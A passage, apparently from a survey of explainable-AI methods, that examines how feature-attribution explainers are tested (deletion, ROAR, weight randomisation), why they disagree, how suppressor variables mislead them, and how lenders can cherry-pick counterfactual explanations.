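The most common test, known as pixel flipping or deletion, takes a trained model, an input and an explanation that ranks the input's features. For an image, the computer replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral value such as grey, runs the model again, and records the model's score for the class it originally predicted. It then repeats this down the ranking. The explanation does well if the score drops quickly, because the model then seems to have depended on the pixels at the top of the ranking. Averaging over many images gives one number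 per explanation method.

Some researchers remove the lowest-ranked pixels first instead, so the score should drop slowly if the explanation is good. Others start with a blank image and insert the highest-ranked pixels first, in which case the score should rise quickly.

The loan formula can't run without a value for income, so a tester who removes the applicant's income has to substitute another value, and the result depends on which one. Consider the applicant with £30,000 in income, £10,000 in debt and three late payments, who scores 0.35. Because the model refused this applicant, replacing the important features should raise the score quickly. Integrated Gradients ranked late payments first, while the plain gradient ranked them last because their gradient was zero. Suppose two testers both use neutral values of £40,000 for income and £5,000 for debt, but one uses zero for late payments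 and the other uses two.

| Neutral value for late payments | Ranking | Score after one replacement | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Zero | Gradient | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Two | Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Two | Gradient | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Integrated Gradients scores higher with the first tester. The second tester changes three late payments to two, which has no effect because late payments beyond two don't change the formula's result, so the gradient scores higher. The model, the applicant and both explanations are the same in each case.

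Deletion also creates inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. A photo may end up with thousands of grey pixels scattered over it. In a medical table, replacing a toddler's height with the average adult height produces a patient who is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 12 kilograms. If the model's score drops on such an input, this could be because the deleted feature was important or because the input is so unusual.

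Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because altered photos differ from those it was trained on. Their image classifier was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, but only 0.5% accurate when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photo. New networks trained on photos altered in the same way were 63.53% accurate. So the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and about five sixths of the original drop came from the difference between the altered photos and the training photos.

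### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It uses an explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10% with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. It then repeats this for larger shares, up to 90%. An explainer does well if the accuracy of the retrained networks drops steeply. Since these networks have seen altered images in training, the drop should mostly reflect lost information.

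The test takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. They compared the explanation methods with two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking and a filter that highlights edges. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third common method did worse than the random ranking on all three image collections, and no better than the edge filter. The only methods that clearly beat the controls add noise to the image many times, compute an explanation for each noisy copy, and combine the explanations by averaging their squares or taking their variance. SmoothGrad, which takes a plain average, also did worse than the random ranking.

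Retraining takes computing time, and it also means the test no longer examines the original model. Suppose a lender's files list income twice, in pounds and in euros, and the model uses only the pounds. A faithful explanation would rank income in pounds highly. But if the lender removes that column and retrains, the new model can use the euros and be just as accurate, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features, and recommend removing features in several steps to see where accuracy drops.

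### Randomising the weights

Another test changes the model instead of the input. Researchers replace a trained network's weights with random numbers, usually one layer at a time, and recompute the explanation for the same image after each step. The explainer passes if its output changes a lot, since the randomised network no longer computes anything useful. In a related test, researchers train a network on shuffled labels, so that it can't learn anything real about the classes, and compare its explanations with those for one trained on the correct labels.

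Julius Adebayo and others introduced these checks in 2018. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the checks exposed explainers whose output depended only on the image. This is a serious failure, because a picture of an object's edges can look like a sensible explanation even if the network had no effect on it.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. An explainer that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because any change in the weights would completely change its output. The test can rule out some bad explainers, but it can't show that the rest are right.

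### The same explainers in a different order

If these tests all measured faithfulness, they should rank explainers in roughly the same order. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) checked this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, using eight explainers and a collection of small photos. They compared the ranking from removing the most important pixels first with the ranking from removing the least important first, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When they filled in the removed pixels with the usual fixed colour, the correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without it.

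Rong and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the shape of the removed area. Suppose a network classifies pictures by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explainer marks the object, and the test paints over it. But a retrained network can classify the picture by the position of the paint, so its accuracy doesn't drop and the explainer gets a bad score. To measure how much information such shapes contain, they trained a network on the masks alone, without any of the photos' pixels. With one explainer's masks, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photos.

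ROAR probably gives the random ranking an unfair advantage, because an explainer's mask may contain a lot of information about the object, while a random mask contains none. This casts some doubt on the finding that common explainers are worse than random.

Rong and colleagues replaced the fixed colour with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, which makes the removed area harder to detect. The correlation between the two orders rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Results with and without retraining also became similar, so they dropped the retraining step and saved about 99% of the computing time. For four versions of Integrated Gradients, the ranks with retraining were:

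| Version | Fixed colour, most important first | Fixed colour, least important first | Better fill-in, either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaged squares | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With the better fill-in, SmoothGrad ranks first and the variance version last. In Hooker and colleagues' experiments, the variance version was one of the two best methods and SmoothGrad was worse than guessing. The photos were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but someone choosing an explainer would draw opposite conclusions from the two papers.

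Some disagreement between removal orders may be legitimate. Rong and colleagues note that an explainer could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than the most relevant ones. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) gives another reason. If an explainer highlights scattered pixels across a ship, the surrounding pixels still show the ship after the highlighted ones are removed. If it highlights a compact area, removing that area can also remove the ship's outline. The compact explanation then does better when the most important pixels are removed first, regardless of which pixels the network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also finds that the blurriness of an explanation persistently biases scores, both in ROAR and in the version with the better fill-in.

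Picard and colleagues tested over 15 explainers on more than 2,000 photos, varying only what replaced the deleted pixels. The deletion test ranked the explainers very differently depending on whether they used noise, single colours, local averages or partly scrambled images. They also proved that this can happen with a linear model. If the test sets a feature to zero, the model's output changes by the feature's weight times its value, so explainers that rank features by this product score best, including Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1, the average change is half the weight, whatever the feature's value, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best. A feature with a weight of 5 and a value of 0 is therefore irrelevant in the first version of the test but may be the most important feature in the second.

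Inserting pixels into a blank image gave more stable rankings, but 80% of the score came from images very unlike the training data. A more realistic fill-in doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the deleted snow, it will probably paint more snow, and the background will wrongly appear unimportant. Picard and colleagues propose a fill-in image computed separately for each network, which removes information while being less out-of-distribution for the network than the alternatives. They present it as a better compromise between these aims.

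Tests that aren't variants of one another also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts a study by Richard Tomsett and others in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, and the explainer that scored highest on one measure often scored lowest on another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes a benchmark that combines rankings from multiple settings. Reporting several measures makes it harder for the developers of a new explainer to report only the measure that favours it. But an average of rankings is useful only if the tests measure the same thing with different errors, and there is good reason to doubt that they do.

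### What an explanation claims

In November 2026, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argued that many of the disagreements aren't measurement errors. They compare three measures:

- **Comprehensiveness** is how much the model's score drops when one removes the features that the explanation names. A large drop is good.
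- **Sufficiency** is how much the score drops when one keeps only those features. A small drop is good.
- **Infidelity** treats the importance scores as a prediction. For many small changes to the input, the test compares the predicted change in the model's output with the actual one and averages the squared error. A small error is good.

There is a proof that any two of these faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. For example, suppose a film review contains the words "excellent", "superb" and "moving". A model starts at 0.50, adds 0.25 if the review contains "excellent" or "superb" or both, and adds 0.20 for "moving", so the review scores 0.95. One explanation names "excellent" and another names "moving". Sufficiency measures how well the named word preserves the score when the other words are removed. Keeping only "excellent" gives 0.75 and keeping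 only "moving" gives 0.70, so "excellent" is better by sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the named word is removed. Removing "excellent" changes nothing, because "superb" is still there, while removing "moving" lowers the score to 0.75, so "moving" is better by comprehensiveness.

Both results are valid, because saying that "excellent" explains the prediction could mean that the prediction needed the word or that the word is largely sufficient to produce it. Highlighting the word doesn't show which is meant. Infidelity tests another claim, that the importance scores accurately predict changes in the output. Doubling all the scores would make these predictions wrong but leave the ranking, and therefore the deletion results, unchanged.

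Shanklin and colleagues fit eight measures into one framework and conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. An explanation should be accurate about the model, but one also has to specify what it claims, which changes to the input are relevant, and how to combine the results. They think these choices should depend on how the explanation will be used. American lenders, for example, must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. Under the official guidance, they can find these reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark or with all applicants. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, so even a fairly detailed law leaves part of the definition open.

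This account is more convincing than the hope that one measure of faithfulness will turn out to be the true one. It also means that the claim "our explainer is more faithful" is incomplete until the explainer's developers name the measure and say why it suits the purpose.

### A faithful explanation that misleads

Haufe and colleagues argue that even if researchers agreed on a test of faithfulness, it wouldn't show that explanations are correct. They call an explanation correct if it gives the right answer to a formally stated question. Many people use explainers to answer questions about the world as well as the model, such as which genes are related to a disease or whether a model relies on medically relevant symptoms.

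Their simplest example has a target Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features. X2 is random noise that has nothing to do with Y. X1 is the target with this noise subtracted:

X1 = Y − X2

Adding the two features cancels the noise, so the best model is X1 + X2, which always equals Y and gives both features a weight of 1. Yet X2 alone carries no information about Y. Like the patient's age in Haufe and colleagues' blood pressure example, X2 is a suppressor variable, which improves prediction only by cancelling noise in another feature.

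Suppose X2 follows a standard normal distribution and the deletion test replaces it with its average, zero. The model's output is then X1, which has the correct sign unless the noise pushes it to the wrong side of zero. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to about 84%, and an explainer that highlights X2 is credited with finding an important feature. Retraining the model without X2 gives the same result, because the best model that uses only X1 is also 84% accurate. If the test shuffles X2 between cases instead of setting it to zero, accuracy falls further, to 76%, because the model now adds the wrong noise to X1. A gradient explanation that highlights X2 also passes the weight randomisation test, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights and so changes whenever they do.

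The explainers behave in the same way. In one case, Y is +1 and X2 is 1.5, so X1 is −0.5 and the model's output is 1. In the table, Integrated Gradients uses zero as the baseline for both features. Marginal SHAP draws the values of unrevealed features from the whole population, while conditional SHAP draws them from cases that match the revealed features. The Pattern method computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output.

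| Explainer | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| SHAP, marginal | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| SHAP, conditional | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Nearest counterfactual | −1 instead of −0.5 | 1 instead of 1.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients and marginal SHAP give X2 more than 100% of the credit for the correct prediction and count X1 as evidence against it. The arithmetic is right, and X2 did push the output up. But a scientist who read these scores as a discovery about Y would be investigating pure noise.

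### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn this complaint into a formal requirement. An explainer has the statistical association property if it marks a feature Xj as important, by giving it a clearly non-zero score, only when Xj and the target Y are statistically dependent. An explainer may still leave out associated features, and one that gives every feature a score of zero satisfies the property trivially. Haufe and colleagues therefore call the property necessary for most purposes of explainable AI, but not sufficient.

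Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out which methods have the property. They used a slightly more general example in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated, and derived a formula for each method's scores. These methods give a non-zero score to the suppressor:

- gradients, LIME and Integrated Gradients
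- both versions of SHAP
- counterfactual explanations
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of a feature
- permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model gets when one shuffles a feature
- pixel flipping, if one treats the drop in performance as an importance score

The suppressor can have the larger weight, so ignoring low scores doesn't solve the problem. In this example, the suppressor's weight is c × s1/s2 times the informative feature's weight in magnitude, where c is the strength of the correlation between the noise in the two features, s1 is the noise level in the informative feature, and s2 is the noise level in the suppressor. If the correlation is 0.8 and the informative feature has three times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large.

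Pattern gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero. So does FIRM, a related method that measures how much the model's average output varies with a feature, and so does one way of calculating Shapley values, which divides up the share of variation the model explains. All three use the correlations in the data, while most of the methods that fail rely mainly on the model. Using correlations isn't always enough, however. The conditional version of SHAP also uses them but gives X2 a score of 0.73, because X2 adds a lot of information about the output once X1 is known.

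The result applies to interpretable models too. The formula X1 + X2 is easy to read, but a reader who concludes from its weights that both variables are related to Y will be wrong about one of them.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Because correctness refers to the data, researchers can test for it by creating their own datasets. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), which describes unit tests for explainers, the usual measures show only roughly how an explainer compares with others, because the correct scores are unknown. In an artificial dataset, the designer decides which features are related to the target and can count how many of them an explainer finds.

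*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) builds such a benchmark from images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class of an image affects a blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, affects the upper left and upper right corners, and noise affects the whole image. A classifier can use the upper right corner to subtract the distraction from the upper left. But nothing in the right half is related to the class, so the benchmark counts any importance score there as a false alarm.

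In one study, researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, trained linear classifiers on them, and ran explainers on the classifiers. The main measure was the probability that a pixel related to the class gets a higher importance score than one that isn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and two permutation methods stayed at around 0.6. SHAP did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM and two extensions of Pattern to neural networks came close to 1.

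Other teams have built similar benchmarks from more realistic data. Haufe and colleagues list several, including one that uses brain scans with artificial lesions and one that uses texts for predicting gender. In all of them, an experiment can refute the claim that an explainer finds the relevant features, much as it can refute a claim about accuracy. But the designers still had to choose what "relevant" means, and this choice largely determines which explainer scores best. In the linear benchmark, a feature is relevant if it covaries with the class, and Pattern computes covariances, so its win is unsurprising.

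For a single image, the two winning neural-network versions of Pattern returned almost the same map as for the whole dataset, and it barely resembled the image. They are good at showing which pixels are generally related to the class, but they explain little about why the classifier made a particular decision.

The definition works poorly when features matter only in combination. If two fair coins are tossed and Y is 1 when exactly one lands heads, each coin on its own is independent of Y. An explainer with the statistical association property must therefore give both coins a score of zero, although together they determine Y completely. Most people would find this explanation misleading. In the benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the information about a class can lie entirely in the dependencies between features, and leave a better definition for such cases to future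 work. The property is a reasonable requirement when looking for individual features related to a disease, but it is too strict as a general definition of importance.

### True to the model or true to the data

An obvious objection to Haufe and colleagues is that the model does use X2. Its weight is 1, and without it the model is wrong in 16% of cases. A score of zero for X2 would therefore mislead a developer who wants to know which inputs the model needs. If the sensor that measures X2 broke, the developer would learn that the model depends on it only from the model's mistakes.

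Wilming and colleagues partly accept this. They define two sets of important features, those that influence the model and those that are associated with the target, and agree that knowing the first set can help with debugging. They think problems arise when people mistake the first set for the second. Researchers often describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

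Both definitions are precise in the example, and they can differ in either direction. The lender discussed earlier stores income in pounds and in euros, but its model uses only the figure in pounds.

| Feature | Does the model use it? | Is it associated with the target? |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | yes | yes |
| X2 | yes | no |
| Income in pounds | yes | yes |
| Income in euros | no | yes |

Pattern gives X2 a score of zero, as Haufe and colleagues want, but it gives income in euros a positive score because that column covaries with the model's output. Both scores would mislead an auditor who wants to know which columns the model uses, while the gradient's scores would not. The gradient would mislead a scientist looking for variables related to the target, because it gives X2 a nonzero score and income in euros a score of zero.

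The same dispute arose over the two versions of SHAP. According to Wilming and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee originally proposed the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which is easier to compute. Later researchers developed better ways to calculate the conditional version, while others argued that it was flawed and the marginal one was right. If the model simply outputs income in pounds, marginal SHAP attributes the whole output to the pounds column, while conditional SHAP splits it equally between the two columns. The marginal version describes the model accurately, but it relies on impossible inputs, such as an applicant whose income is £30,000 in one column and the equivalent of £90,000 in the other. The conditional version avoids these inputs, but it can suggest that a model uses a feature when it does not.

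Sometimes correct answers to both questions aren't enough. Suppose an auditor finds that a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing the effect of sex from a biased test score. Haufe and colleagues point out that most explainers can't distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on how the data were generated. The first use could be illegal, while an employer would probably defend the second as fairer than ignoring sex.

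The rules on loan refusals show how one feature can require different treatment for different purposes. Suppose the number of late payments in a borrower's file depends partly on how many of the borrower's creditors report to the credit bureau, and that the number of reporting creditors is unrelated to repayment. A good model would adjust for the number of reporting creditors, which makes it a suppressor. The American guidance that Shanklin and colleagues discuss requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so the lender has to name the number of reporting creditors if it was a principal reason for a refusal.

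But refusal notices are also supposed to help people improve their applications. An unreliable borrower who read this notice might open accounts with more creditors who report. The model's expected number of late payments would then rise, but so would the number in the file, so the score would stay about the same.

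## What happens when explainers are compared

The function f = 3a + b outputs 8 when a = 1 and b = 5. The gradient scores are the slopes, 3 for a and 1 for b, so the gradient ranks a first. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 3 for a and 5 for b, because raising a from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the output and raising b from 0 to 5 adds 5, whichever changes first. Shapley values therefore rank b first.

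Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, so someone who asks only "which feature is more important?" will get a different answer from each method.

Small changes to the set-up can also reverse either ranking. If someone records b in tens, the function becomes 3a + 10b with b = 0.5. The gradient becomes (3, 10), so b ranks first, while the Shapley values stay at (3, 5). If b is kept in its original units but its baseline is 4 instead of zero, the Shapley values are (3, 1), the same as the original gradient.

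### How often explainers disagree

Researchers call such conflicts the disagreement problem, a term that Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, credit to Satyapriya Krishna and others. Krishna's team first interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. The interviewees considered two explanations to disagree if they named different top features, put them in a different order, or gave them different signs. The team turned these intuitions into six measures. The simplest compares the k highest-scoring features of two explanations:

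feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

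Even how much two explainers disagree depends on the measure. For f = 3a + b, feature agreement between the gradient and the Shapley values is 0 if k = 1 and 1 if k = 2. Sign agreement for k = 2 is also 1, but the rank correlation is −1.

Krishna's team applied these measures to six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works on any model), the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. They used four datasets and six kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks.

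Two datasets were tables. One had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predicted whether COMPAS rated a defendant as high-risk. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Feature agreement for the top five features looked better, partly because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three, and random lists share 71% on average. Disagreement was stronger on the other table, which had 20 features for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression.

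Explainers disagreed more on text. When the team compared the top 11 words in sentences from news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. For photos, the result depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored segments of the image and had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

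The team then showed 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations for the neural network's predictions about defendants. In 68% of the answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the pairs to cover various levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't measure how common disagreement is in practice. Participants said they would rely on KernelSHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and on Gradient × Input in 7.0%.

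About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recently it was published. Another 32% were that the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tables. None of these reasons concerned what the explanation was for. Choosing by intuition is risky because people will choose an explanation that makes the model look sensible over one that correctly shows it doing something strange.

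Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring something, such as how closely an explanation matches the model.

### Why they disagree

Krishna's team suspected that complex models make it harder for explainers to find the true explanation, so that different explainers produce different false ones. This may happen, but it can't fully account for the disagreement, since the explainers disagree even about a model as simple as 3a + b.

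Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a better account. They prove that eight popular explainers all do the same kind of thing. Each fits a linear function g to the model f near the input x₀, by choosing the g that minimises an expected loss:

g* = the g that minimises E[loss(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and its distribution defines the neighbourhood in which g should match f. The explainers differ in which neighbourhood they use and in their loss, which compares either the outputs or the slopes of f and g. The weights of the fitted g are the explanation.

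| How the explainer changes the input | Explainers | Scores for 3a + b at (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds random noise to each feature | Gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | (3, 1) |
| Shrinks the whole input towards zero | Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | (3, 5) |
| Sets some features to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | (3, 5) |

C-LIME is a variant of LIME for continuous features, and occlusion removes one feature at a time. The plain gradient is the limiting case as the noise becomes very small. LIME appears in the last row because its usual version switches features on and off. The earlier LIME example, in which made-up loan applicants had varying numbers of late payments, is closer to C-LIME.

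The last column follows from a general result. If the model is linear, explainers that add noise return its weights, and the others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues tested this on linear models of life expectancy and home-equity loans, and the explainers fell into these two groups, as predicted.

The same split appears in much of the data from Krishna's team. On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients with Gradient × Input, but pairs from different rows disagreed strongly. LIME and KernelSHAP, which agreed closely on image segments, are in the same row. The account fits the text results less well, because the gradient and Gradient × Input shared 61% of their top words, more than most pairs did, despite being in different rows.

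Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood. Suppose every linear function has an error of at least d at some input. Then any linear explanation, however well it fits one neighbourhood, has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. To prove this, they find an input where the explanation has such an error and choose a neighbourhood that contains it.

In the loan formula, for example, the gradient of zero at three late payments is exact for anyone with two or more. But extending that flat line to an applicant with none gives an error of 0.20. The best single straight line for zero to four late payments is still off by 0.05 in places.

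The theorem has two limitations. The neighbourhood where an explanation fails may contain only inputs that nobody cares about, and if the model is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. But the theorem still means that calling an explainer "the best" is incomplete without specifying a neighbourhood.

The results of testing explainers also depend on the neighbourhood, as with the deletion tests described earlier. Han and colleagues found that explainers that add noise did best when the test also added noise, while the others did best when the test set features to zero.

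Han and colleagues propose choosing an explainer that recovers the model's weights whenever the model is itself a simple function of the right form. For continuous features, this rule favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, so the answer for 3a + b would be (3, 1). The rule is sensible for someone who wants to know the weights, but someone who wants to know what makes up the output of 8 needs (3, 5), and the rule gives them no reason to prefer the weights.

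### Picking the explanation that suits

When several explanations are defensible, whoever provides them can choose which one to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that this is useful when everyone has the same goal. Data scientists debugging their own company's model can look at several explanations and use whichever helps. But a lender that has to justify refusing a loan has an incentive to pick the explanation that makes it look best.

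*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024), which draws on about 92,000 explanations, finds very high disagreement between methods. When several counterfactuals are available, a malicious provider can choose one that includes or leaves out particular features.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose loan application Bob has refused. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. He doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob has said he prefers explanations that change fewer features, so by his own standard he should have given her the explanation about gender, which changes only one.

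Hinns and colleagues consider a provider with a set of models and explanation methods, and a measure for ranking the explanations these produce. They define an explanation as cherry-picked if it isn't at the top of that ranking. This definition doesn't require agreement about what a good explanation is, because it uses the provider's own measure.

But a provider can choose the measure after seeing the explanations. In another of their examples, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job earns €25,000. One counterfactual changes her income to €28,000 and her gender to male. Another changes her income to €26,000, her job to a permanent one and her age to 31. If the provider counts changed features, the first is better because it changes two instead of three. If the provider rescales the features and measures distance, the second is slightly closer, at 1.025 against 1.044. Both measures are standard,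 so a provider who wants to hide the role of gender can announce distance as its measure.

An auditor would struggle to catch a provider that secretly avoids certain explanations. Hinns and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a model trained on census data. In their setup, the provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features but secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, relationship or marital status. Even with the full code and random seeds, an auditor who checked the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong. Eight of the first 100 cases exposed the provider's selection.

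An auditor without the seeds has to compare averages, which are even less helpful. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the counterfactuals that avoided the sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones. This was possible because the search stops at the first counterfactual that works, so the results depend heavily on chance. Hinns and colleagues conclude that standardising the procedure in advance is better than looking for manipulation afterwards.

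Researchers who develop explainers have a similar freedom, because faithfulness tests rank explainers inconsistently and a developer can usually find a test on which a new method does well. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that with so many metrics available, users are unsure how to choose a method. The inconsistent rankings are also why explainers have no equivalent of the leaderboards for predictive models. People argue about which datasets those leaderboards should use, but once they agree, models are ranked by their number of correct predictions.

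People can be selective about accuracy too. A lender could report accuracy instead of a less flattering recall figure, or test ten models and mention only the best. But an outsider with the test set can recompute any of these numbers and see what the lender left out. To check Bob's work, Alice would need his model, his methods and an honest account of what he was trying to optimise.

### Whether disagreement matters when the questions differ

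One reply is that different questions can have different answers. The fraud detector described earlier has an accuracy of 99.9% and a precision of 1%, and these numbers don't contradict each other. Perhaps (3, 1) and (3, 5) don't contradict each other either.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* develops this reply. It argues that a disagreement between two explainers is informative about the model only to the extent that they share the same settings, such as the baseline and the way they remove features. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects the settings. The survey therefore recommends some checks before anyone reports a disagreement:

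1. Do both explainers address the same output, and do they divide the input into the same features?
2. Do they use the same baseline and the same method of removing features?
3. How large is the error from sampling or other approximations?

If a difference remains when all of these match, the disagreement is real. By this standard, the gradient and the Shapley values for 3a + b do not disagree.

The checks are useful, but the principle behind them seems too strong. For the refused loan applicant, the gradient for late payments was zero, while Integrated Gradients gave late payments the largest score, −0.20. The two explainers have different settings, but together they correctly show that the model counted the late payments heavily against the applicant and that having one fewer wouldn't have helped. *XALIGN* (2026) likewise treats disagreement as a source of insight into a model's behaviour.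 But getting this insight requires knowing what each explainer computes, and the participants who chose by intuition or habit probably weren't using the disagreement this way.

A single method can also produce different explanations when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) describes how a heat map can shift with the size of the grey square used to cover parts of an image. The paper suggests that different baselines can help answer different scientific questions. This is more reasonable when a scientist picks the baseline to fit the question than when they use the software's default.

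Some disagreements remain even after we narrow the question. *GRANITE* (2026) excludes comparisons between different kinds of explanation, such as one about a single prediction and one about the whole model. This leaves differences in how explainers handle missing features and interactions, which can arise even for a feature that enters the model linearly, if it depends on other features. Marginal and conditional SHAP differ in this way on the lender's unused column of incomes in euros.

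The reply is right that many disagreements are harmless to someone who knows the settings and has a precise question, but accepting it also means accepting much of what the critics say. Unlike "accuracy" and "precision", which each name one formula, "importance" can refer to many. If a lender tells an applicant that late payments were the most important factor, the applicant cannot tell which formula the lender used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist so that researchers would at least report the baseline and other settings, which would help other researchers more than applicants.

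### Averaging explanations

Other researchers have tried to remove the disagreement. The simplest way is to average the explanations, as people do with predictions. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) analyses this by hypothesising that each input has a "true" explanation. Then, for squared error,

error of the average = average error − disagreement between the methods

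where disagreement is the variance of their scores. For example, the two scores for b are 1 and 5, and their average is 3. If the true score is 5, the squared errors of the two methods are 16 and 0, which average 8. The variance is 4, so the error of the average is 8 − 4 = 4. Averaging therefore does better than picking a method at random, though worse than picking the right one.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that there is a single true explanation. Averaging several people's guesses at the weight of an ox gives a better estimate because they are all estimating the same quantity. If one method computes slopes of (3, 1) for a and b and another computes contributions of (3, 5), the average, (3, 3), is neither a set of slopes nor a set of contributions. It also implies that a and b are equally important, which neither method found.

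Explainers also use different scales, so one with large scores can dominate the average. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) therefore rescales each set of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before averaging. In the example, (3, 1) becomes (1, −1) and (3, 5) becomes (−1, 1), so both features average 0.

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages rankings instead, and penalises features if the methods disagree about their sign, treating this as a symptom of instability. This makes sense for methods that measure the same thing. But the loan applicant's income had a positive gradient and a negative SHAP score, and combining those two methods this way would penalise income even though both signs were correct.

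A more careful approach is to choose a criterion first, then combine explanations to do well on it. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) proves that a weighted mix of two explanations is at most as sensitive to small changes in the input as the weighted average of their sensitivities. This guarantee doesn't require a true explanation to compare against. But low sensitivity alone doesn't make an explanation good, since an explainer that gave every applicant the same scores would have a sensitivity of zero.

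*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) also optimises the weights used to combine explainers, and finds that the best weights depend heavily on the model and vary a lot between inputs. So no fixed set of weights seems to work in every case, and someone still has to choose the criteria for "best".

### Training models so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model rather than the explainers. They train a neural network with an added penalty for disagreement between its gradient and its Integrated Gradients. They measure disagreement by the correlation between the two sets of scores and between their ranks. A parameter sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary prediction loss.

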